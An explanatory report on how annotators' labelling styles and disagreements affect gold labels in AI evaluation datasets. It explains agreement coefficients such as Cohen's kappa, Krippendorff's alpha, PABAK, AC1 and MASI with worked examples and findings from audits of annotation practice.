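# How annotators' labelling styles and disagreements affect the reliability of human-labelled AI evaluation datasets

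## How evaluation datasets get their labels

A human-labelled evaluation dataset is a collection of items, such as sentences, photographs or video clips, that people called annotators have labelled. The label (or set of labels) that counts as correct for an item is its gold label. Developers use these datasets to score AI systems. The system labels the same items, and its score is the share of its answers that match the gold labels, or some refinement of that share.

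A "gold" label is the one a dataset treats as correct, whether or not anyone has shown it to be true. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from LabelMe, a collection of photographs of scenes. One picture has the gold label "street", but every annotator in a later crowdsourcing exercise chose "inside city". Both labels fit, yet a system that answered "inside city" would be marked wrong, and nobody could tell why from its final score.

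Annotators disagree on nearly every kind of task, including some that look mechanical. Uma and colleagues report systematic disagreement over parts of speech, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Dataset builders therefore have to decide how to handle conflicting labels, and their decision affects the scores models get on the dataset.

### From items to a score

The simplest way to label a dataset is to hire one expert. This was workable for the small and medium-sized datasets that were normal until about 2010, but it makes every label depend on one person's skill and biases. Larger projects moved to having two or three experts label each item and then settling their disagreements. Crowdsourcing then made labels faster and much cheaper to collect by paying many people, usually non-experts, small amounts to share the work.

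The stages are much the same whoever does the labelling. *EmoS* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a benchmark of emotions in video. To choose the items, the team took clips from an existing dataset drawn from the sitcom *Friends*, threw out those shorter than a second or spoiled by canned laughter, and added a Chinese dataset and fifty monologues from films and television dramas.

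The next step is to define the label scheme, which lists the labels an annotator may use, and the guidelines, which explain when to use each one. Guidelines can run to many pages for expert annotators or fit on one screen for crowdworkers. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend testing both in a pilot study on a small set of items that includes as many hard cases as possible. Annotators should then work in batches, and the project's managers should check each batch and correct the guidelines before releasing the next one. If the guidelines change too much, early and late labels no longer mean the same thing, and someone has to redo the early ones.

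Several annotators then label each item independently. Guo and colleagues used three per clip, which is a common number. The dataset's creators then combine each item's labels into a single "gold label" in one of two broad ways. In adjudication, another person, often an expert, reviews the conflicting labels and decides the final one. In aggregation, a rule determines the final label. The best-known rule is majority voting, which keeps the label most annotators chose.

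The last step is scoring, where researchers may also choose which clips to count. Guo and colleagues reported their main results on 800 clips with high-confidence labels, where confidence reflects how far the annotators agreed and how much certainty a statistical model assigned to the combined label. Google's Gemini 3 matched the gold label on 61% of these clips. The annotators' disagreements therefore affected both the gold labels and the selection of clips used for the headline figure.

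### Single-label and multi-label tasks

In a single-label task, the annotator picks one label for each item. In a multi-label task, an item may receive several labels, so a clip can be both sad and fearful. Guo and colleagues asked annotators to give each Chinese clip one label from a list of seven basic emotions and as many as applied from a finer list of 28. All three annotators chose the same basic emotion on 2,001 of 4,403 clips, or 45%. Their multi-label answers were identical on only 8% of clips in one part of the data and 24% in the other, which a different trio had labelled. Some of that drop comes from having 28 labels to choose from instead of seven, but annotators in a multi-label task can also disagree about how many labels to give.

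In an invented example, three annotators, E, P and C, each label four clips. The guidelines let them give each clip as many emotions as they like, or answer "unsure".

| Clip | E (expansive) | P (parsimonious) | C (conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anger, disgust, sadness | anger | anger |
| 2 | joy, surprise | joy | neutral |
| 3 | sadness, fear | sadness | unsure |
| 4 | joy | joy | joy |

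Each annotator has a labelling style, a recurring way of applying labels across items. The three styles here follow ones that Guo and colleagues observed. E is expansive and gives more labels per item than the others. P is parsimonious and gives only the dominant emotion. C is conservative and falls back on "neutral" or "unsure" when a clip is ambiguous. "Neutral" means that the clip shows no particular emotion, whereas "unsure" is an abstention, meaning that C cannot judge. Label cardinality is the average number of labels per item, so E's is 8 ÷ 4 = 2 and P's is 1.

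P's label is in E's set on every clip, but all three records match exactly only on clip 4, so a strict count puts three-way agreement at one clip in four. E and P match exactly on one clip, while P and C match on two, even though P and C contradict each other on clip 2 and E and P never do. Counting exact matches therefore makes P and C appear to agree more than E and P.

The table doesn't show whether E and P agree. When P leaves out "disgust" on clip 1, P may have seen no disgust, or may have seen it and thought it not worth listing. Labelling guidelines could settle which. If the guideline was "mark every emotion present", the omission would be a judgment that disgust was absent, but if it was "mark the main emotion", E would be breaking the rule.

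Majority voting on each label separately keeps the labels that at least two of the three annotators chose. The results are anger, joy, sadness and joy, the same labels P chose. A system that answered as P did would score four out of four, and one that answered as E did would score one if only exact matches count.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if repeating the labelling would give the same labels, either from the same people later on or from different people using the same guidelines. They are valid if they capture what they are meant to capture. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, and point out that nobody can measure validity directly. Researchers therefore measure agreement instead.

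High agreement does not always mean that the labels are correct. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items. For example, if the guidelines for the four clips told annotators to mark joy whenever someone smiles, annotators would agree closely on smiling faces but mislabel every embarrassed smile as joy.

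A more realistic instruction would tell E to name only the strongest emotion. If that is the emotion P names, their records match on all four clips and reliability improves. Whether validity improves depends on the dataset's purpose. The instruction loses nothing needed to test whether a system can spot the main emotion, but it removes the labels needed to test whether the system notices mixed feelings.

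Even a check for plain errors can mislead when it covers only a small sample. TACRED is a dataset for classifying the relation between two entities in a sentence. Its creators inspected 300 of the finished items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Klie and colleagues report that a later team checked every item in the dataset and put the figure at 23.9%.

### What dataset builders report

Readers can judge little about how a dataset was labelled unless its builders describe the process, and often they do not. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an early audit of machine-learning papers in social computing, found that just under half of the papers with new human labels did not say whether more than one annotator had seen each item. Of the 37 papers that used several annotators, 70% reported some measure of agreement.

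Klie and colleagues looked at publications that introduced text datasets, using a catalogue from late 2022. Of those with human annotators, 52% reported how much the annotators agreed. Among publications with several labels per item to combine, 34% used majority voting, 14% had skilled annotators decide each item, and in 46% the method was unclear or missing. Only two publications used the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method that researchers had been recommending for years.

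The largest audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. Its counts work out to 34% of tasks with a reported agreement measure in 2018–2021 and 42% in 2022–2025. These shares are lower than Klie's partly because they include tasks with a single annotator, which have no other annotator's labels to compare.

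In both periods, the papers described no way of resolving disagreements for about three quarters of the tasks, a category that also includes single-annotator tasks and simple averaging of ratings. Majority voting accounted for 14% of all tasks in the earlier period and 12% in the later one. Among tasks with a stated method, its share fell from 62% to 49%, while discussion until the annotators reached consensus rose from 13% to 23%. Only 14 tasks in eight years kept the full spread of answers. These figures are approximate, since the language model matched the researchers' own reading on this question about 80% of the time. It is still plausible that majority voting is becoming somewhat less common, and that discussion is replacing it far more often than statistical methods are.

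The same gaps appear in studies where people judge AI output directly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long passages of generated text. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported how much the annotators agreed. Around 30% of all the papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

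As Kunilovskaya and colleagues acknowledge, a team that didn't report a step may still have done it, and some of these teams surely did more than they reported. Either way, in a large share of cases, someone deciding whether to believe a benchmark score cannot find out how far the annotators agreed or what happened to the rejected labels.

### Four views of a trustworthy gold label

Researchers also disagree about what a good report should show. Some think a gold label deserves trust when independent annotators following the same guidelines agree on it more often than they would by chance. On this view, clips 2 and 3 indicate a problem with the guidelines, which the dataset's builders should fix before labelling anything else.

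Another view is that each item has one true label, which annotators report with errors. The task is then to estimate that label and each annotator's error rates together. If annotator C says "neutral" on hundreds of clips that are probably joyful, C's "neutral" counts for less in the estimate.

People who want to preserve annotators' disagreement doubt that every item has a single true label. Uma and colleagues quote their slogan, "disagreement is signal, not noise". Supporters of this view would store clip 2 as a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each emotion: two thirds joy, one third surprise and one third neutral.

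The remaining view is that the correct label is the one supported by evidence other than the annotators' judgments, such as a source document, a specialist's inspection or a later event. For clip 3, that evidence might be the rest of the scene, which could show that all three annotators were wrong.

These views are compatible to a point, since a dataset can report agreement, publish the individual labels and check a sample against evidence, but they conflict on three questions. The first is how much disagreement comes from labelling style. If E and P saw the same thing in clip 1 and only reported it differently, better instructions would remove the disagreement, and storing it as information about the clip would be a mistake. The second is how the rule for combining labels affects the gold standard. Majority voting gave all four clips the same labels as P, while a rule that kept every label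 would have favoured E. The third is whether annotators should be free to abstain. C's "unsure" on clip 3 could be a missing vote, a lapse of effort or the most accurate answer in the table, and each reading leads to a different gold label.

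## The case for judging labels by agreement between annotators

The case for agreement comes from content analysis, the branch of social science in which people sort articles, speeches or advertisements into categories and researchers draw conclusions from the counts. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask whether such data reflect properties of the material, on which other people could agree too, or only the idiosyncrasies of the people who sorted it. If they reflect only idiosyncrasies, anything a researcher computes from them depends partly on whom the project hired. Likewise, if a new set of annotators would have given a benchmark different gold labels, the same system would have got a different score.

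Projects measure agreement because nobody can measure validity directly. As Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, no answer key exists until the annotators have made one, so a project can only check whether the labelling gives the same results when a different person repeats it. The same person might remember their earlier answers. If the results differ, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, either some of the annotators are wrong or the label scheme does not suit the data. In either case, the labels are not a good basis for a conclusion.

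This reasoning holds only if the annotators work separately and rely on the written guidelines alone. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns against choosing annotators from among close acquaintances, training them without documenting how, or letting them settle doubtful cases by consensus. These practices raise agreement without making the labels easier for outsiders to reproduce. The warning about consensus matters for current datasets because discussion is increasingly used instead of majority voting to resolve disagreements. Discussion may well improve the labels, but only the labels from before the discussion can show whether another team would have arrived at the same ones.

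### Percent agreement and its flaw

Suppose that annotators A and B read the same 100 online comments and decide whether each one contains a threat.

| | B: threat | B: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: no threat | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

A and B gave the same answer on 2 + 90 = 92 of the 100 comments, so their percent agreement is 92%. A flagged six comments as threats, and B flagged only two of those six. Nearly all of their agreement comes from harmless comments.

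Percentage agreement becomes more misleading as a label gets rarer. Artstein describes a task in which annotators mark where a scientific text renames a gene, which involves about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the words.

Percent agreement also depends on how many labels the scheme has. Two people choosing at random will agree half the time with two labels, but only a third of the time with three. Agreement of 70% is therefore further above chance with three labels than with two.

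### How the coefficients correct for chance

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what the annotators' label frequencies alone would produce. The usual formula is:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) ÷ (1 − Ae)

Here Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance would give.

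Deciding what "chance" means is difficult, and a second invented example shows how the definitions differ. In it, A and B watch 100 film clips and say whether each one shows sadness.

| | B: sad | B: not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sad | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A: not sad | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (20 + 50) ÷ 100 = 0.70. Jacob Cohen (1960) calculated chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates. A labels half the clips "sad" and B labels a fifth of them "sad". If they answered independently of each other and of the clips, both would say "sad" on 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the clips and "not sad" on 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Chance agreement is therefore 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50, and Cohen's kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

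Scott (1955) pooled the two annotators' labels instead. Of A and B's 200 labels, 70 are "sad", a share of 0.35. Two annotators who both used "sad" at that rate would agree by chance on 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 of the clips. Scott's pi is (0.70 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545) = 0.34.

Fleiss (1971) extended pi to any fixed number of annotators per item. For each item, he calculated the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators say "sad" and the third does not, one pair out of three agrees, and the item scores 0.33. Observed agreement is the average of these scores, and chance agreement comes from the pooled label shares, as in pi. Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, which has confused readers because with two annotators it reduces to Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Papers that report "kappa" therefore need to specify which coefficient they used.

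Krippendorff's alpha has a different form, based on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the observed disagreement, which is 0.30 for the sadness labels. De is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, whatever items they came from. The pool holds 70 "sad" and 130 "not sad" labels, so two labels drawn without replacement differ with probability 2 × 70 × 130 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.457. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.457 = 0.344, compared with 0.341 for pi. The entire difference comes from drawing without replacement, which matters less as the pool grows.

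Artstein and Poesio also show algebraically that, when labels can only match or differ, alpha and pi converge as the number of items or annotators increases. James mistakenly states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels. The sadness labels are a counterexample, with alpha at 0.34 and kappa at 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa can come close by accident in very small samples. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people judge ten items, and alpha is 0.095, kappa is 0.091 and Scott's pi is 0.048. When the same pattern repeats over 1,000 items, alpha falls to 0.048 while kappa stays at 0.091.

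| Measure | Where chance agreement comes from | Threat labels | Sadness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label rates | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi (and Fleiss' kappa for two annotators) | Pooled label rates | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, drawn without replacement | 0.29 | 0.34 |

One practical advantage of Krippendorff's alpha over the other agreement measures is that it copes with missing labels, which are normal in crowdsourcing because few annotators label every item. For an item with m labels, alpha counts every pair of labels but divides by m − 1, so each label carries the same weight however many other labels the item has. If an item has only one label, that label is excluded because it can't be paired.

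Alpha also allows some disagreements to count for more than others. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most of their disagreements were by one step. Alpha was 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same and 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the scale into account. The same kind of weighting makes it possible to compare sets of labels, as multi-label tasks require.

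### When annotators use a label at different rates

A also called every clip sad that B called sad. Since A used the label 50 times and B used it 20 times, they could agree on at most 20 sad clips and 50 that were not sad. The observed agreement of 0.70 is therefore the highest their label rates allow, and the highest possible kappa is 0.40. The two disagreed only because A used the label more often.

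For the threat labels, by contrast, A and B each flagged six comments, so their rates allowed a kappa of 1, and all of their disagreement is over which comments to flag. The two kappas alone, 0.29 and 0.40, don't show this difference, but reporting the maximum kappa next to the actual one would. The maximum would not explain why A says "sad" so often, because the table is the same whether A sees more sadness in the clips or needs less of it before reporting it.

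Unequal rates also affect the choice between kappa and pi. Artstein and Poesio give an example with the same percent agreement (70%) and the same pi (0.34) as the sadness labels. In their example, one annotator used the first label on 30 items and the other used it on 40, and kappa was 0.35. For the sadness labels, with rates of 50 and 20, kappa is higher, at 0.40, even though the annotators' habits differ more and they agree no more often. This is one of the two "paradoxes" of kappa that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990.

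Hayes and Krippendorff think kappa is unsuitable for measuring reliability because it gives a higher result when one annotator consistently uses a label more than another. That difference is a systematic disagreement, and hence evidence that a new team would get different labels, but it raises kappa by lowering the chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio agree that pi or alpha is the right choice for judging reproducibility, because projects often measure agreement on a small sample and then have one person label each remaining item. The measure should therefore reflect how well any two arbitrary annotators would agree, rather than the particular two who labelled the sample.

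They do find a use for kappa, which they explain with two stock analysts, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". These two will agree less often than two analysts with similar leanings, but when both say "buy", that is better evidence for buying than the same advice from two optimists. Kappa gives credit for agreement between people with opposite leanings, so it gives some indication of how far to trust the labels they agree on.

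For most datasets, the choice changes little. The gap between kappa and pi is

kappa − pi = B × (1 − Ao) ÷ [(1 − Ae for kappa) × (1 − Ae for pi)]

where B is pi's chance agreement minus kappa's. For the sadness labels B is 0.545 − 0.50 = 0.045, and the gap is 0.06, in an example with very different rates. The gap shrinks as agreement rises and, other things being equal, as the number of annotators grows. Artstein and Poesio say that it took them a good deal of experimentation to construct an example in which the two coefficients fell on opposite sides of 0.80.

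### When one label is rare

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be low when agreement is very high. A and B agree on 92% of the comments, but since each of them says "no threat" 94% of the time, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887. Their agreement exceeds chance by 0.033 out of a possible 0.113, so kappa is 0.29.

Artstein and Poesio think the low figure is justified, though many researchers feel it is unfair to the annotators. When one label covers almost everything, annotators can reach high agreement by giving it every time without looking, so they should be judged on whether they find the same exceptions. Artstein and Poesio show that when the less common label and disagreements are both rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. For the threats, that share is two out of six, or 0.33.

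Kappa can be high even when a label is rare. *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) gives a worked example in which two annotators looked for claims in a paper of 667 sentences. One marked five sentences and the other six, with four in common. Each annotator applied the label to less than 1% of the sentences, but kappa was still about 0.72.

Two alternatives give higher values. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes chance agreement at one half for a two-label task, regardless of how often the annotators used each label. It equals 2 × Ao − 1, which is 0.84 for the threat labels. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes dominant. With two labels, this term is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the pooled share of either label. For the threat labels, it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

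PABAK for two labels is just percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. It is also a special case of an old coefficient called S, which assumes that every available label is equally likely by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff object that labels annotators rarely or never use inflate S, and Artstein and Poesio note that a project could raise its S by adding unneeded labels.

AC1 is open to a similar complaint. If A and B in the example each flagged six comments but had none in common, percent agreement would be 88% and kappa would be −0.06, but PABAK would be 0.76 and AC1 would be 0.86. AC1 is therefore unsuitable for checking whether "threat" means the same thing to both annotators, because it can reach 0.86 when they have never agreed on a threat.

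*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of experts judge whether individual points in peer reviews were correct. On 568 points written by human reviewers, the experts agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. On 340 points written by AI reviewers, agreement and AC1 were only slightly higher, at 87.6% and 0.84, but kappa was 0.47. The experts were apparently much better at spotting the same errors in the AI reviews, and this difference barely affects AC1.

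### The AI-scientist traces

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents reason during research tasks. A language model labelled the steps in each agent's record, or trace, as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and labelled the links between steps. To check this labelling, three experts independently reviewed 25 of the 626 traces and judged nearly all of the model's labels correct.

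Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 92.6%, PABAK averaged 0.853 and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rarely the experts chose "incorrect", and treat PABAK as the more informative figure.

Results for individual pairs of experts are more informative than the averages. Two of the experts, R2 and R3, agreed on 98.8% of the 415 steps they both reviewed, but their kappa was −0.006. These figures imply that R2 rejected two steps and R3 rejected three, with no step rejected by both. R1 was much stricter. Of the 416 steps that R1 and R3 both reviewed, R1 rejected 26 and R3 rejected three, all of which R1 also rejected. Their kappa was 0.197, the highest possible with such different rejection rates. The low kappa for R2 and R3 therefore reflects their failure to find any of the same faults, while the one for R1 and R3 reflects different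 thresholds, much like those of A and B on the sadness labels.

Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. The study's main results are about how often certain patterns occur, for instance that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. If experts reject only a few percent of the labels, these figures are probably close to correct, and percent agreement is enough to support that conclusion. But the review does not establish that experts can reliably tell a wrong label from a right one, so their rejections are not suitable as gold labels for a system that detects annotation errors.

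Kappa is undefined in the extreme case where both annotators give every item the same label. *AVCORP* (2026), a study of deception in a game with hidden roles, had two annotators check 200 reasoning traces against several criteria. When both passed every trace on a criterion, observed and chance agreement were both 1, so the formula became zero divided by zero. PABAK was at least 0.94 on every criterion, but two annotators who passed every trace without reading it would have got a PABAK of 1.

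Choosing a better sample helps more than choosing another coefficient. *Hippo* (2026), a study of AI agents that use websites, checked a model's verdicts on whether the agents had truly succeeded or had merely been lucky. Two annotators labelled a sample of 100 traces of each kind and agreed on 195 of the 200 (97.5%), with a kappa of 0.95. Their percent agreement was slightly lower than that of R2 and R3, but they had about a hundred chances to agree on each answer. However, as *Hippo* acknowledges, these figures describe the balanced sample and not the mix of traces that the agents actually produce.

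### How high is high enough?

Two sets of cut-offs for agreement are widely used. Landis and Koch proposed one in 1977, and medical researchers adopted it. On their scale, agreement up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff set a stricter standard, asking for at least 0.800 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800.

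Neither set of thresholds is based on a calculation of how much harm a given amount of disagreement does. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff offered the lower boundary of 0.67 very cautiously, but researchers in computational linguistics turned it into a pass mark. He later described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard". In their own annotation projects, Artstein and Poesio found that only agreement values above 0.8 accompanied labels of reasonable quality. Yet they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose, because researchers have built useful collections of annotated dialogue and discourse with values of around 0.7.

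In practice, papers often use the cut-offs to attach an encouraging adjective to a number. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI systems doing research, set a target of 0.67 and described an alpha of 0.711 for reasoning quality as "substantial", though Krippendorff would accept that value only for tentative conclusions. The two annotators were language models, and the project plans a study with human experts. The adjectives mean little, because they can change with the statistic. When experts judged the human-written peer reviews, the same judgments showed "slight" agreement according to kappa and "almost perfect" agreement according to AC1 on Landis and Koch's scale.

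A good overall figure can also hide unreliable labels in part of the data. Artstein reports a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786, just below Krippendorff's threshold. The character tried to answer when it was confident that it had understood the question, and changed the subject when it was not. Alpha was 0.794 for the attempted answers but 0.097 for the evasions, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell that evasions were generally less coherent than answers, but they could not reliably tell a better evasion from a worse one. A system's score on that half of the data would therefore be nearly meaningless.

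### The uncertainty in an agreement figure

A cut-off is even harder to apply when the coefficient itself is uncertain. For the threat labels, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of roughly −0.07 to 0.65, so the real level of agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to "substantial". The interval is this wide because only ten of the hundred comments contain a threat according to any annotator.

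There is no simple formula for alpha's confidence interval, so Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample at random from the pairs of labels in the data, calculates alpha, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The newspaper ratings had an alpha of 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff also counted how often the resampled values fell below a given standard. There was about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80, so the ratings probably met the looser standard but not the stricter one.

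Some papers report instead that agreement is significantly better than chance. This is a very weak claim, because trained annotators will do better than guessing unless the guidelines are terrible. Users of the dataset need to know how far the annotators fall short of perfect agreement.

Krippendorff also recommends a sample large enough for each label to produce at least five agreements by chance, a rule of thumb repeated in *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti. A and B would both say "threat" by chance on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of comments, so they would need to read about 1,400 comments to satisfy the rule.

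### The reliability of averaged labels

These coefficients measure how well one annotator's labels match another's. But many datasets publish labels that combine several annotators' answers, and a combined label is usually more stable than any single annotator's.

For numerical ratings, researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. James lists separate versions for a single rating and for the average of k ratings. If a single rating has reliability r, the standard formula for the average is:

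reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula also works for yes-or-no labels if one scores them as 1 and 0 and publishes the share of annotators who said yes. That share can be fairly reliable even when individual labels are not. If r is the alpha of 0.34 from the sadness labels, the share who say "sad" would have a reliability of about 0.72 with five annotators drawn from the same population, and about 0.84 with ten.

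The formula does not apply directly to majority votes, but a project can measure their reliability by giving the same items to two separate panels and comparing the panels' combined labels. James reports that Wong and Paritosh developed this idea as k-rater reliability, because the usual coefficients often underestimate how stable combined labels are. The higher figure applies only if every item gets k labels. A project that uses five annotators for its agreement study and one for everything else can claim only the single-annotator figure.

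### Agreement with one's own earlier labels

Some of the disagreement between two people would also appear if one person labelled the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, measured how much. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items from each of four language tasks, such as spotting offensive posts and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Two weeks later they labelled the same items again. They gave the same answer as before 74.2% of the time on average, and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time.

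Annotators disagreed with their own earlier labels on about 26% of items and with other annotators on about 33%. Much of the apparent disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individuals being inconsistent. The experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary data, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Still, even the most consistent of the sixteen annotators repeated only 81.5% of their labels.

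Self-agreement, or how consistently annotators repeat their own labels, might help explain why they disagree with each other. If annotators are consistent but differ from one another, they may hold different views on the question. If they are inconsistent, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this idea by having two researchers classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Agreement between the two researchers ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their classifications did not predict which items had high or low self-agreement or agreement between annotators.

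Measuring annotators' self-agreement is useful even when the cause of their inconsistency is unknown, because if annotators cannot reproduce their own labels, others are unlikely to reproduce them. Few projects measure it. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a collection of more than 80,000 language-processing papers and found 56 that reported self-agreement, over half of them about machine translation.

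### Can annotators agree on a wrong label?

Annotators can agree on a wrong label, and defenders of agreement admit this. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses who share a prejudice and give the same false account of an event. Krippendorff ranks accuracy, meaning a match with a trusted standard, above agreement as evidence that data are sound. He still relies on agreement because such standards seldom exist, and a project that already had one for all its items would not need annotators.

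Using more annotators partly protects against shared mistakes. Artstein and Poesio recommend at least three, because two people may happen to share an odd reading of the guidelines. Krippendorff wants the annotators to reflect the variety of people who will rely on the data. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, or the guidelines prescribe it, adding people only makes the wrong label look more secure, and evidence from outside the labelling is needed to expose it.

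Agreement is thus more useful for rejecting labels than for confirming them, and even rejecting them on this basis needs some care. Artstein and Poesio discuss simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which machine-learning systems learned successfully from very noisy labels, as long as the disagreements followed no pattern the system could pick up. Artstein and Poesio reply that labels can be learnable without being meaningful, and that some agreement between people is the minimum evidence that labels describe anything real. This reply is convincing when each label comes from one person, but less so when labels are combined, because five annotators who agree poorly with one another can still produce an average that another five would reproduce. The label that the dataset publishes has to be reproducible, and a low kappa between individual annotators does not establish whether it is.

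## Measuring agreement when an item can carry several labels

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa all assume that each annotator gives an item exactly one label. In a multi-label task, each annotator gives an item a set of labels, and two annotators' sets can match, partly overlap or share no labels.

The quickest way to apply kappa to items with several labels is to treat each combination of labels as its own category. An annotator who chose "joy" then disagrees as much with one who chose "joy and surprise" as with one who chose "anger". Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations* that this also inflates the number of categories. A list of 28 emotions allows more than 268 million combinations.

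If kappa counts two label sets as agreeing only when they are identical, it ignores partial overlap, as the four film clips show. E labelled them "anger, disgust, sadness", "joy, surprise", "sadness, fear" and "joy". P labelled them "anger", "joy", "sadness" and "joy". Their sets match only on the last clip, so observed agreement is 0.25. The only set both of them used is "joy" alone, which E gave to a quarter of the clips and P to half, so chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and kappa is (0.25 − 0.125) ÷ (1 − 0.125) = 0.14. Kappa would still be 0.14 if P had labelled the first three clips "joy", "sadness" and "anger", even though P would then share no label with E on any of those three.

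### Credit for partial overlap

Exact match is the share of items on which two annotators gave identical sets. Jaccard overlap is more forgiving. It is the number of labels two sets share, divided by the number of different labels in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

On clip 1, E and P used three different labels between them and shared one, so their overlap is 1/3. Their overlap is 1/2 on each of clips 2 and 3 and 1 on clip 4, so the average is 0.58.

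P and C overlap completely on clips 1 and 4 and not at all on clip 2, where P chose "joy" and C chose "neutral". On clip 3, C answered "unsure". If we treat that as a missing answer, the clip drops out and the average is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, but if we count it as a label, the average is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. Whether P agrees more with C or with E therefore depends on how we treat this one answer.

Dice overlap, 2 × |A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|), is closely related to Jaccard. It equals the F1 score of one set measured against the other, and F1 is a common way to score systems. F1 combines precision, the share of an annotator's labels that are in the reference set, with recall, the share of the reference set that the annotator found. With E's sets as the reference, P's precision is 1 on every clip and P's recall averages 0.58. We can tell from these two figures, but not from F1 alone, that P's labels are a subset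 of E's on every clip.

Jaccard also gives the same score to different kinds of disagreement. "Sadness" against "sadness, fear, anger" scores 1/3, and so does "sadness, fear" against "sadness, anger". In the first pair, one annotator only left out labels that the other used, while in the second, each annotator named an emotion that the other did not. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed MASI, a measure that separates the two cases. It multiplies Jaccard by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label of its own, and by 0 if they share nothing. The first pair scores 0.22 and the second 0.11.

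| Measure | E and P | P and C, "unsure" missing | P and C, "unsure" as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MASI | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Dice overlap (F1) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The figures for P and C are the same in every row because both give single answers, which either match or don't. In the last column, P and C agree more than E and P by exact match and MASI, but less by Jaccard and Dice.

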